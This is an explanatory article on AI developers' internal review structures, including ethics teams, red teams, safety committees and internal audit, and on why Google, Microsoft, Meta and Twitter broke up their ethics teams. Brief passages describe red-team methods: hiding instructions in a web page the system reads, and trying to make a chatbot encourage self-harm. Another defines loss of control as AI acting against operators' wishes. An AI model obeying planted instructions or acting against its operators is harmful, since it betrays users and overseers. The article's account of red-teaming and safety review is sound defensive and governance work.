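# Dedicated AI ethics teams and distributed internal review at AI developers

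## What kinds of internal review do AI developers have?

Internal review is the work an AI developer's own staff do to find and reduce the harm its systems might cause. For example, a hiring tool may rank women below equally qualified men, or a chatbot may give a suicidal user dangerous advice. Regulators, journalists and outside testing firms look for the same problems, but insiders have more data and can finish their checks before the public sees the product, as Rakova, Yang and colleagues noted in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Companies usually call this work responsible AI, which covers the fairness, safety, transparency and social effects of their systems.

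A company can review its AI through a dedicated ethics team, a standing group with its own head and staff, whose main job is to find and reduce the harms of the company's AI. Or it can use distributed review, which divides the work among committees, testers, product staff, lawyers and others, with no single team responsible for the whole. A company can also combine the two. Microsoft has both a central Office of Responsible AI and "champions" in its product groups, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Several companies have moved from a dedicated team towards distributed review, and whether that can work depends on what each kind of reviewer can see and do.

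### The review functions

The table shows the usual form of each function, but companies vary a good deal, and two bodies with the same name may have different powers.

| Function | Who sits on it | When it sees a product | What it can learn | Advises or decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated ethics team | Full-time engineers, researchers and product managers under their own head | At any stage, provided somebody tells the team | A fair amount about many products, within what product teams share | Usually advises |
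| Embedded reviewer | One person in a product or research team, who reports to its manager | From the first idea | Nearly everything about one product, little about the others | Advises the manager |
| Product review | Product staff fill in forms; privacy, legal and risk specialists read them | At fixed checkpoints before launch | What the forms ask and the staff answer | Can hold up a launch until the steps are complete |
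| Red team | Testers, in-house or hired | Once there is a working system to attack | How the system behaves under attack | Advises |
| Safety committee | Executives and senior staff with other main duties | Shortly before a release or another risky step | Summaries and test results that staff prepare | Advises at some companies, decides at others |
| Board committee | Company directors, many of them part-time | At major releases, or only in periodic reports | What management and auditors tell it | Oversees management; its charter settles whether it can stop a release |
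| Internal audit | Auditors under a chief audit executive | On a schedule, often after launch | In principle, any record or employee | Reports to the board; does not decide releases |

A dedicated ethics team's tasks include measuring a product's harms, advising on how to reduce them, running the software tools for doing so, internal auditing and red teaming, according to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), a study of people who do this work at American technology companies. The team has no product of its own, so it learns about product teams' plans either because a company rule requires them to share those plans or through personal contacts. One interviewee described having to "go out and find the products to work with".

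In product review, by contrast, teams bring their products to the reviewers. At Microsoft, employees answer a small set of factual questions about what they are building, and the answers determine which requirements apply and whether the case goes to specialists. In its guidance, Microsoft also asks teams to consider "unsupported uses", which its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes as foreseeable uses that the system was not designed or evaluated for. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release and handled more than 450 cases in its separate programme for sensitive uses.

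A red team tests the system itself, trying to make it misbehave in ways the standard tests would miss. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) defines red teaming as "unstructured, adversarial testing designed to uncover unexpected risk vectors". Testers may write deceptive requests or hide instructions in a web page that the system will read.

Teams and committees are easy to confuse because a company may call either one its ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a team as a permanent group of employees with its own area of responsibility, and a committee as a temporary group whose members usually serve in addition to their main activity. Many corporate committees are permanent, so the more useful distinction is how much time members have. Someone who gives an ethics board one or two hours a week can read a summary and question the person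 who wrote it, but can hardly run a test or sit with engineers while they fix a problem. A committee that can meet only when the company convenes it will also be slow in an emergency.

"Internal audit" also has two meanings. People often use it for any audit that a company carries out on itself. In corporate governance, it means a unit that checks whether the company's risk management and other controls work, is independent of senior management, and reports to the board of directors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses this narrower meaning. The unit is the third line in the "three lines model" of corporate risk management. Its auditors would check whether the red team's tests were sound and whether managers acted on the results, but would leave most of the testing to others.

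In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe what internal auditors might examine at companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors could review the model, the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response), or the company's governance, including its safety committee and release approvals. They could do this once a year or continuously. Their access might be limited to policies and organisation charts, or include staff interviews, incident records, code and logs. Much of this is still a proposal for AI developers. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that existing checks cover company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages this kind of review by requiring signatories to make someone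 responsible for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

### Advice and the power to block

Reviewers with blocking power have formal authority to stop or delay a release, while advisory reviewers can only try to persuade someone else to do it.

Companies' descriptions of their release decisions show the difference between bodies that advise and bodies that decide. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from different departments recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend going ahead, or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections. At Google,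 by contrast, a Launch Review forum in the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, approves model releases. Google also has a council of senior managers and directors on the long-term risks of advanced AI, which only makes recommendations.

A review body with formal authority may still be overruled. Schuett and colleagues point out that a body inside the company can hardly make legally binding decisions, because senior management or the board can disband it. A contract can give an outside body binding powers, though few companies are likely to want such a contract. Advisers still have some leverage, because they can threaten to resign or make their disagreement public. Rakova and colleagues reported a workshop recommendation that companies create "veto ability across levels", so that people at the top would not be the only ones able to say no.

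### One feature, from idea to launch

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember what users say about their sleep and moods, and to ask about it the next time they open the app.

Suppose a product manager writes a short proposal for a chatbot feature. If the team has an embedded reviewer, she is present when the team discusses it, and she can ask whether teenagers will get the feature while that decision is still easy to change. The dedicated ethics team might hear about the proposal then, or four months later. If it hears early, it can raise matters that the proposal leaves out, such as whether lonely users will start to rely on the chatbot in place of friends, and what happens when a violent partner picks up the user's phone and reads what the chatbot remembers.

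Some weeks later, the team has a prototype and fills in the product review forms. The forms include a question about whether the feature handles health information, so a privacy lawyer gets involved. Another question is whether the feature could cause someone serious psychological harm. At Microsoft, a yes would make the feature a "Sensitive Use", and staff of the Office of Responsible AI would then work through the risks with the engineers.

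The red team comes next, since it needs a chatbot to test. Its members try to get the chatbot to encourage self-harm or to store false memories, such as a diagnosis the user never had. They write up what worked, and the product team decides what to fix.

The safety committee may never see the feature. If it reviews only new models with dangerous capabilities, a memory function on an existing model will not come before it. If it also reviews product launches, it gets a summary of a few pages near the end, perhaps after marketing has set the date. An executive then approves the launch.

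After launch, other staff watch how people use the feature. OpenAI (2025) gives this task to its platform safety teams, which write the rules for users, monitor behaviour, act against misuse and pass what they learn back to the teams working earlier in the process. The board committee may read one line about the launch in a periodic report. A year later, an internal auditor might check whether the product team fixed the problems the red team found before launch, but would leave it to others to judge whether the feature was a good idea.

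### The five jobs of a dedicated team

A dedicated team may do up to five jobs, and a company that wants to replace the team has to find someone to do each one.

- Noticing harms nobody asked about. The question about the violent partner was on no form. Somebody thought of it, and had the time and the standing to pursue it.
- Setting standards. Principles such as "be fair" are too vague to build from. Someone must decide how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable, which tests to run, and which products must take them.
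- Helping product staff fix problems. This is mostly engineering and design work, such as building a filter, collecting better data or rewriting what the chatbot says to a user in distress.
- Advising on or deciding releases.
- Keeping knowledge from one product to the next. Some of it is in documents. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, use "documentation" for the record of how a system was designed, built and evaluated, so far as it bears on responsible AI, and they connect missing records with knowledge that fails to pass between teams. The rest is in people's heads, for example why the company dropped a similar feature three years ago.

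The number of ethics staff at a company doesn't show which of an ethics team's jobs are still being done. A company might break up a team of ten and place every member in a product group. They may well fix more problems than before, since they now sit beside the engineers, but two of the team's jobs would be lost if nobody owned the company-wide standard or remembered what other groups learned last year. Alternatively, the company might break up the team and lose most of its members, while a legal department takes over the standard and a committee takes over release advice, so that those two jobs continue.

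An organisation chart can also leave out work that was never anyone's official duty. Rakova and colleagues distinguish people with official responsible-AI roles from volunteers who do the work outside their job description. Work that depends on a volunteer can stop when that person changes roles, without anyone deciding to end it or announcing that it has ended.

### Ethics teams and safety teams

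At companies that have both ethics and safety teams, the ethics team usually deals with bias, privacy and effects on society, and the safety team with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Catastrophic misuse includes using AI to help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably stop them.

Microsoft has separate criteria for reviewing how an AI system is used and what a model can do. Its Sensitive Uses programme covers uses that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers advanced capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Staff can test a model for these capabilities before anyone has chosen a product to put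 it in, but they can't answer most ethics questions until they know who will use the system and for what.

The boundary between the two kinds of team shifts. Both have reason to review a chatbot that talks a vulnerable person into self-harm, and Google has added harmful manipulation of users to the severe risks that its frontier framework covers.

The difference matters much less for the question of structure. A bias specialist and a bioweapons specialist both need to hear about a system early, and both may have to ask a manager to delay a release the manager wants. Each also has a reporting line, the chain of managers who set the reviewer's budget, pay and future, and those managers may be the ones who want the release. Evidence about one kind of team is therefore relevant to the other, with some caution, because executives may take a risk of mass casualties more seriously than a risk of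 unfair loan decisions.

### Decoupling

Companies themselves publish most descriptions of how their review works, and these documents set out the intended process. Daily practice can differ, a problem that scholars of organisations call decoupling. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, defines decoupling as a gap between an organisation's stated principles or policies and its day-to-day practice. Ahlawat and colleagues apply the idea to structures as well as policies. For example, a company can have an ethics team with a head and a budget, and still ship the same products it would have shipped without one.

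Distributed review can fail when a company splits accountability across several teams without clear roles, because everyone can regard the responsibility as shared and nobody acts on it. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* describes this problem as a diffusion of accountability. For example, a lawyer may assume that the red team checked whether users become dependent on a chatbot, while the red team assumes that the review form covered it.

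The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell identified a less obvious kind of decoupling, means-ends decoupling, in which staff carry out the policy but it does little for its stated goal. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) calls AI ethics a prime candidate for it. With the memory feature, ordinary decoupling would occur if the product team filled in the forms a week after launch and backdated them. Means-ends decoupling would occur if the team answered every question honestly and on time, but the form had no question about whether people will come to depend on the chatbot.

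## Why did companies set up ethics teams and then break them up?

The best-known AI ethics teams were set up from 2017 onwards. By early 2024, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter had closed them, split them up or put them under new managers. The companies mostly said that reviewers do more good inside product groups than in a central team, while former staff more often blamed the rush to release products. Neither side is impartial, because the companies were responding to bad publicity and many of the staff had just lost their jobs or seen colleagues lose theirs.

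### How the teams began

By 2017, software was helping to decide parole, loans and mortgages, and many people in the industry feared that biased data would make it repeat past discrimination. Google's Ethical AI group grew out of Margaret Mitchell's work on the problem, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen employees and academics. Mitchell had come to Google from Microsoft in 2016 to look for ways to make its systems fairer. In 2017, two colleagues who wanted to do the same work asked her to become their manager. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, said it existed because Mitchell "pushed for it to be a team", not because of Google's generosity.

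Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. She was already well known for a study showing that commercial facial recognition made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on white men. The group was part of Google's research division and reported to Samy Bengio and, above him, Jeff Dean, the head of AI research. It published papers and advised other parts of the company.

Google's other ethics team, Responsible Innovation, grew out of employees' objections in 2018 to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google supplied AI for analysing drone footage. Google responded with a set of AI Principles, as 9to5Google reported, and Jen Gennai, who had led user research in the company's trust and safety department, founded the team to apply them. By December 2018, Google had three levels of review. Gennai's team ran the process day to day and made the first assessment of each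 project, a group of senior experts gave technical advice, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

Facebook, now Meta, set up its own Responsible Innovation team the same year. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, founded it to help product teams find and address "potential harms to society in all that we build" (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). It had about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists, who consulted academics, users and outside privacy experts about new products. Meta had a separate Responsible AI team, which worked on how the company trained its AI systems.

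Microsoft started with a research-led advisory committee called Aether in 2017 and added the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. It also had an Ethics and Society team inside its AI organisation. That team peaked in 2020 at roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Twitter's team was called META (Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability) and was unrelated to the company Meta.

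### Google's Ethical AI group

The group had been in conflict with the rest of Google for about two years before its leaders left. Gebru and Mitchell had complained to Dean about harassment and discrimination in the research division, though Google says many accounts of those complaints are inaccurate. In spring 2020, Gebru wanted to study whether the self-driving cars of Waymo, a sister company, detected pedestrians of every skin tone equally well. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to talk to Waymo first, and the talks went on for months. But Dean also helped Gebru get a promotion that spring, and he had approved new posts for the team.

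Gebru's employment at Google ended after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. In November 2020, a vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru refused and set conditions, saying she would agree on a leaving date if Google could not meet them. On 2 December, Kacholia replied that Google accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions and that Google chose the date, but Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

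Dean and Gebru disagree more sharply about how Google had reviewed the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both versions. Dean told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. She then received an order to retract it, and nobody would tell her who had objected. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the two-week rule evenly at the time.

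Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021, Google locked her out of its network after she used automated software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021). Google dismissed her on 19 February and said an investigation had found that she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said most of this was "news to me", according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*. Her search and her criticism took place in the same few weeks, so it is very hard for an outsider to judge which led to her dismissal.

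Google kept the group after these departures. The day before it dismissed Mitchell, it put Ethical AI and several other fairness teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who reported to Dean, according to Fortune (2021). The change took Kacholia out of the team's reporting line, as its members had demanded in December. In May 2021, Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200.

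A year later, the two sides still disagreed about the results. Hanna, who had left by then, said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Google declined to give figures. Tulsee Doshi, head of product in Croak's organisation, said that a single leadership had given the work clearer goals and more contact with the rest of the company. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, thought Google was heading in the right direction but said product groups outside research did not have to get ethics reviews from his division. In his experience, the division had to persuade them that ethics would make a better product, and if it failed, they went ahead anyway.

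### Google's Responsible Innovation team

In 2022, Google enlarged Gennai's team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) presents these changes as a sign of "growing maturity". By then the team reviewed hundreds of projects a year, tested products for bias, ran workshops for engineers, and kept a library of past cases for reviewers to consult.

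OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following month Google's leaders declared a "code red". Gennai then told her team that some compromises might be necessary. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal and based on 18 current and former workers and internal documents, reports that she suggested a product might be ready for launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85 per cent. In March 2023, she overruled members of her team who had judged the chatbot Bard unready. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch.

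Google did more reviews under this pressure. In early 2023, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, apart from those for research papers, Google Cloud and a few sensitive subjects such as biometrics. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that by the end of the year the company was reviewing all its generative AI projects and had carried out more than 500 reviews, over twice as many as the year before. Google also said it was folding AI reviews into its general risk management so that it could handle more of them.

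In January 2024, Gennai left, and Google moved about 90 per cent of her team into the trust and safety department of its global affairs division. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Google said the move would bring responsible AI to the centre of its trust and safety work. Employees were worried, and the company gave few details about how reviews would work. The article is short and quotes no employees, so it is weak evidence of how most of the team felt.

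### Microsoft kept the rule-writers

In October 2022, Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023, it told the remaining members that it was eliminating their jobs as part of a round of 10,000 layoffs.

Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the October cut. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team he was moving people because the pressure from Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider, because the team had always been concerned with the company's effect on society. He declined, saying the pressures were still the same. He also said the team was not going away, and that the company was "putting more of the energy within the individual product teams".

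Microsoft made the same case publicly two months after the layoffs. In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), the head of its Office of Responsible AI wrote that a single team could not have met the company's objectives. Microsoft had therefore copied its existing approach to privacy, security and accessibility, with a senior leader for responsible AI in each main business group and a network of champions under those leaders. It had put more money into the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models, and had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design. Nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI across the company, 129 of them full time.

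By the end of 2023, the number of people working on responsible AI at Microsoft had risen to more than 400 (Nguyen, 2024), and the company said over half of them did so full-time. The full-time staff must have grown from 129 to more than 200, which supports Microsoft's claim that it was investing more in the work. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), published by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, estimates that this was still at most 4 per cent of the company's AI workforce. Microsoft's figure of 350 also included people in policy and sales, who are unlikely to have replaced the designers on the old team.

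A former member of the team told Platformer that product staff would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how to apply the principles and created rules where none existed. It had also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harm a planned system might do. One employee said that closing the team left a gap in the overall design of AI products.

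Microsoft removed the team that turned principles into designs but kept the office that wrote the rules, so "Microsoft cut its ethics team" is a poor description. In TechTarget's *Reasons for and effects of Microsoft cutting AI ethics unit*, Cansu Canca, an AI ethicist at Northeastern University, objected that this choice reduced ethics to "rules and compliance", when rules are only the start of the work. The headlines also drew attention to the smaller cut, in March, when seven people lost their jobs. The team had already lost most of its capacity in October, unnoticed outside the company.

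### Meta, Twitter and Twitch

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Its revenue had just fallen for the first time since it went public, and in July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned that teams would shrink. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and would find other roles for most of its members, though it did not guarantee everyone a job. Six months later, Meta said most of them were still at the company and working directly with product teams (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*).

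Meta's Responsible AI team lasted until November 2023, when the company moved the members to its generative AI product group and to AI infrastructure projects to bring them "closer to the development of core products and technologies". ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* accepts that this makes some sense. But Business Insider had earlier reported that the team had little autonomy and that a restructuring that year had already reduced it to a "shell". Meta had started to decentralise the team in 2022, so the November announcement completed a change that had been under way for about a year.

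Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022, and the company cut its META team less than a week later, days before it laid off thousands of other employees. According to former employees, the team knew that Musk meant to eliminate it and hurried in the weeks before he arrived to publish months of research on AI ethics and disinformation. The team had also been studying political bias on the platform, work that might have helped Twitter avoid treating some viewpoints unfairly. Twitter gave Bove no explanation because it no longer had a working press office.

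Amazon made a smaller cut in March 2023, when it laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service.

### Who took over the work

The table shows which of a dedicated team's five jobs (noticing harms, setting standards, helping product staff, advising on releases and keeping knowledge) the companies publicly assigned to someone else. Where a company named nobody, someone may still have done the work without a title.

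| Team | Jobs with a named owner afterwards | Jobs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI, after its leaders left in 2020 and 2021 | Noticing harms, helping product staff and keeping knowledge: Croak's organisation | Standards and release advice belonged mainly to Responsible Innovation already |
| Meta Responsible Innovation, 2022 | Helping product staff: former members in product teams | The other four |
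| Twitter META, 2022 | None | All five |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society, 2022–23 | Standards and advice on sensitive releases: Office of Responsible AI. Helping product staff: champions and former members in design teams | Noticing harms that no rule covers; keeping what the team had learned about design |
| Meta Responsible AI, 2023 | Helping product staff: former members in generative AI and infrastructure groups | The other four |
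| Google Responsible Innovation, 2024 | Reviews and related work: trust and safety department | Google did not say who would do which job |

Companies that moved reviewers into product groups could nearly always say who would help the engineers, but they seldom said who would look for harms that no rule covered and no product team had raised, or who would keep track of one group's lessons for others that met the same problem. At Twitter, staff preserved some of their knowledge outside the company through last-minute publications.

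### Competition, layoffs, conflict or maturity

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, Microsoft dispersed most of Ethics and Society, and Twitter cut META before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot's release, the most popular explanation for the closures, doesn't fit the dates very well. Microsoft was already under competitive pressure, however. It had early access to OpenAI's models and wanted to sell them quickly, and Montgomery gave that as his reason for dispersing the team. The recording is probably the best evidence about any of these decisions, because he was explaining himself to the people affected and had no reason to expect anyone else to hear it. Competition may also explain Meta's decision in 2023, since some of its reviewers went straight to the group building generative AI. At Google, competition led managers to accept lower scores and overrule reviewers, but the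 company also doubled the number of reviews.

General layoffs are a weaker explanation. Microsoft made most of the cuts to its ethics team three months before it announced 10,000 layoffs, and the team's last seven members were less than 0.1% of that total. Microsoft and Meta also moved most of their ethics staff to other teams, which saves very little money. Cost may still have mattered at Meta in 2022, when Zuckerberg wanted every part of the company to do more with less, because a team that builds no product of its own is hard to defend in a bad year. Twitter's cut looks more like a new owner's choice than part of a wider saving, because it came before the general layoffs and former staff say Musk had decided on it before he arrived.

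Conflict over criticism clearly mattered in Gebru's case, although Google disputes that it punished her for her views. But Google promised to expand work in their field after losing two leaders, so conflict does not explain why other teams closed. Conflict can still weaken a team that stays open. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, said in Insurance Journal that the period afterwards was "a scary time" because staff responsible for saying when a product wasn't ready wondered whether they would lose their jobs for doing so. The friction was milder at Microsoft, where members of Ethics and Society said they generally tried to support product development, but that managers lost interest in long-term questions once speed became the priority. Industry analyst R. "Ray" Wang told TechTarget he had heard that the team was slowing down work with OpenAI, though he did not say from whom.

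Companies prefer to explain the breakups as a sign that the field has matured. They say a new field needs a specialist team to invent methods, which ordinary departments can then adopt, much as they did with security. If that were the main reason, we would expect a company to build the replacement before closing the team. Microsoft largely did. Its Office of Responsible AI had existed since 2019, and the company published the second version of its company-wide standard in 2022. The explanation fits Google less well. Google moved Responsible Innovation into its compliance office in 2022 and presented the move as a milestone, but moved most of the team out again in January 2024. Meta published no comparable account of new rules or review staff when it closed either of its teams.

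Maturity can't be the whole explanation, even at Microsoft. The company did not invent that argument after the bad press, since Montgomery told the team in October 2022 that product groups would take over its work. But he was describing where the work would go rather than giving a reason for the change. When the employee asked him to reconsider, he talked about the pressure to ship.

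## How much have ethics teams changed products?

Ethics teams have changed some products, most often when a law backed their advice or when the change also made the product work better. Nobody knows how large the overall effect is. Nearly all the evidence comes from interviews with people who do this work, and the rest from a few decisions that became public.

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI work in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers interviewed people in 106 of the studies (27 on average), ran surveys in 28, and held workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them questions, and only two ran controlled experiments. Studies like these can show what practitioners do and how they see their companies, but they provide much weaker evidence about whether a product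 would have been different without those practitioners.

The review found that the work has become more professional. In the early studies, staff who tested for bias had mostly come across a problem by chance or were reacting to a scandal. Studies from 2023 onwards describe regular fairness tests, specialist engineers and designers, and steering committees. Some staff now have performance targets for documentation, which a few years earlier people did only if they cared about it. But more than 120 of the 161 papers, old and new, report that companies rank the work below other AI development, which leaves it short of staff and time. A company can therefore employ fairness engineers with good tools and still release a product that does badly in their tests.

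The same few large companies may appear many times in the review's 120 papers, since about 80 per cent of the papers include participants from the United States and interviewers usually promise to hide employers' names. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published studies of the kind they were reviewing. This calls for some caution about the review's favorable findings, but it hardly explains the unfavorable ones, which reflect poorly on companies like Microsoft.

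New roles and procedures also don't necessarily make products safer. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", a kind of decoupling that is enough to satisfy a regulator. They cite the response to US laws against workplace discrimination. The laws were vague, so employers set up personnel offices and complaint procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good faith even where the treatment of workers stayed the same. Legal scholars later found a similar pattern in privacy.

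Most of the 161 studies concern older, predictive AI. Deng and colleagues found little research on generative AI, and they call for studies inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where pace and stakes may produce different results.

### Measuring a harm and getting it fixed

Ahlawat and colleagues studied the effect on products more directly than most, asking separately about getting a company to adopt an ethics practice and getting it to change a product. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people at eight American technology companies, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Five of the companies sold mainly to businesses and three ran social media platforms. The interviewees were mostly engineers, product managers and researchers who worked with product teams, and several had lost their jobs in layoffs. The interviews took place in the months after ChatGPT's release, a bad time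 for the profession, so the answers may be gloomier than they would have been two years earlier.

The interviewees could usually find and measure a problem, but had much less say over whether anyone fixed it. Measuring a problem has little effect on the product team's work, while fixing it may mean removing a feature or delaying a launch, which someone has to agree to. Several interviewees working on generative AI said the company had known before release about problems that later made the news, but had chosen not to prioritize them.

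Ethics staff lost these arguments mainly because they did not own the product. A product manager decides what engineers work on and when the product ships, and answers for its revenue. The ethics team comes from outside and asks for some of the engineers' time. One applied scientist joined a major launch three months before the shipping date and was in effect told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This happened at a company with clear ethics guidelines and a set release procedure.

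The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team feared misuse and wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle them as an exciting feature to sell, but it accepted the stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. A list of the changes the ethics team secured would look respectable but omit the issue on which the two teams disagreed most.

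Product teams also control what reviewers can see. One team did not give ethics staff access to a version of the system that behaved as it would for customers, so the staff wrote scripts to collect its outputs. When product teams do act, they tend to choose the quickest remedy. Before public demonstrations of its most important new products, one company applied a blocklist to all its systems. The blocklist broke some of them and did not fix the data and design that had caused the problem.

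Many of these people thought their job was to supply good information, and that product managers should make the final decision because they also had to consider cost and usefulness. Many also admitted that they had little insight into how product teams reached their decisions. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, because even the people who gave the advice often could not tell what effect it had.

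Formal release procedures helped, although the scientist with three months to go worked at a company that had them. Where a company required an ethics review before launch, reviewers could insist on essential changes immediately and schedule slower ones for later versions. Ethics work at these companies also no longer depended on whether a particular product manager cared. Some interviewees said that senior leaders read the review documents closely and asked about data that looked cherry-picked.

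### What persuades a product team

Ethics staff had the most success when they could turn an ethical worry into a kind of problem the company already dealt with. Appealing to regulation worked best. An ethics team may be unable to prove to a doubtful engineer that a model will hurt anyone, but a lawyer can say that the law requires a change and what ignoring it could cost. One interviewee said that a single lawyer saying this would override any disagreement among executives. Some companies had whole teams working on documentation or on fairness in ad delivery because of existing or expected laws.

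The other common appeal was to product quality. Fewer businesses will buy a chatbot that invents facts or insults people, so reducing those faults helps sales as well as users. At social media companies, ethics staff looked for ways to treat groups more equally that would also maintain or increase use of the platform. Some did this to avoid an argument about values, while others believed that an ethical product and a good product were the same thing.

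During public crises, such as elections or unrest, reviewers could also alter a model quickly and with less negotiation than usual, and the changes sometimes lasted. One engineer's emergency work on distinguishing types of sensitive content led to a broader project on sensitive content.

One product manager described a limit to these methods. If there was no legal risk in the near future and fairness would seriously hurt the product's results, there was "just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic participation, but the product team was reluctant because the content was too small a part of the platform to affect its main targets. Another interviewee had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team moved to legal compliance. This person said the team was now doing the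 right thing for the business, "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release and improve later. They mean a narrow kind of ethics work that succeeds when it helps with compliance, product quality or a crisis, but has little influence when the right choice would only disadvantage the company.

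An ethics team reviewing the chatbot that remembers its users' moods could cite privacy law if it objected to storing a user's diagnosis, and product quality if the chatbot remembered the diagnosis wrongly. Neither argument would help much if the team worried that lonely people would come to depend on the chatbot, because dependent users open the app more often.

Minimum viable ethics can still prevent a lot of harm. Discriminatory advertising and false medical advice are serious problems, and fixing them helps people even when the company acts out of self-interest. But a legal department or a good testing team might have caught many of the same problems. A company most needs a separate ethics team for harms that no law covers and that don't show up in sales figures, and Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had the least success with those.

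### Older findings and what has changed

Rakova and colleagues described an earlier, more improvised stage, based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven did ethics work voluntarily on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Companies mostly acted after bad publicity, so staff learned to use the fear of it, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release, and only their results persuaded the company to set up a full-time team.

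Most of these interviewees said they had no adequate measure of their own impact, and some thought a misleading measure was worse than none. Product teams counted clicks, new users and revenue, so ethics staff tried to express their work in the same terms, but much of it could not be expressed that way.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without any special ethics role. They found that launch dates, performance measures and constant reorganisations got in the way of ethics work. An intern they call James worked at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged. He had to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He saw no such proof while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before, so the burden of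 proof lay entirely on the people who wanted a change. James also had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what others had already tried.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director on the product side, whom they call Siva. He had never felt a need to consult his company's fairness team, and said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. One interview proves little about directors in general, but it shows that a senior manager can regard his company's fairness team as irrelevant to his work without anyone making him reconsider.

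Ethics staff had nothing formal to rely on, so they depended on personal relationships. They looked for sympathetic engineers, found out who had influence in a team, and avoided words such as "fairness" that might put people on the defensive. Some suffered personally as a result. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to have to tell a team to stop a launch without the seniority or protection to do so safely.

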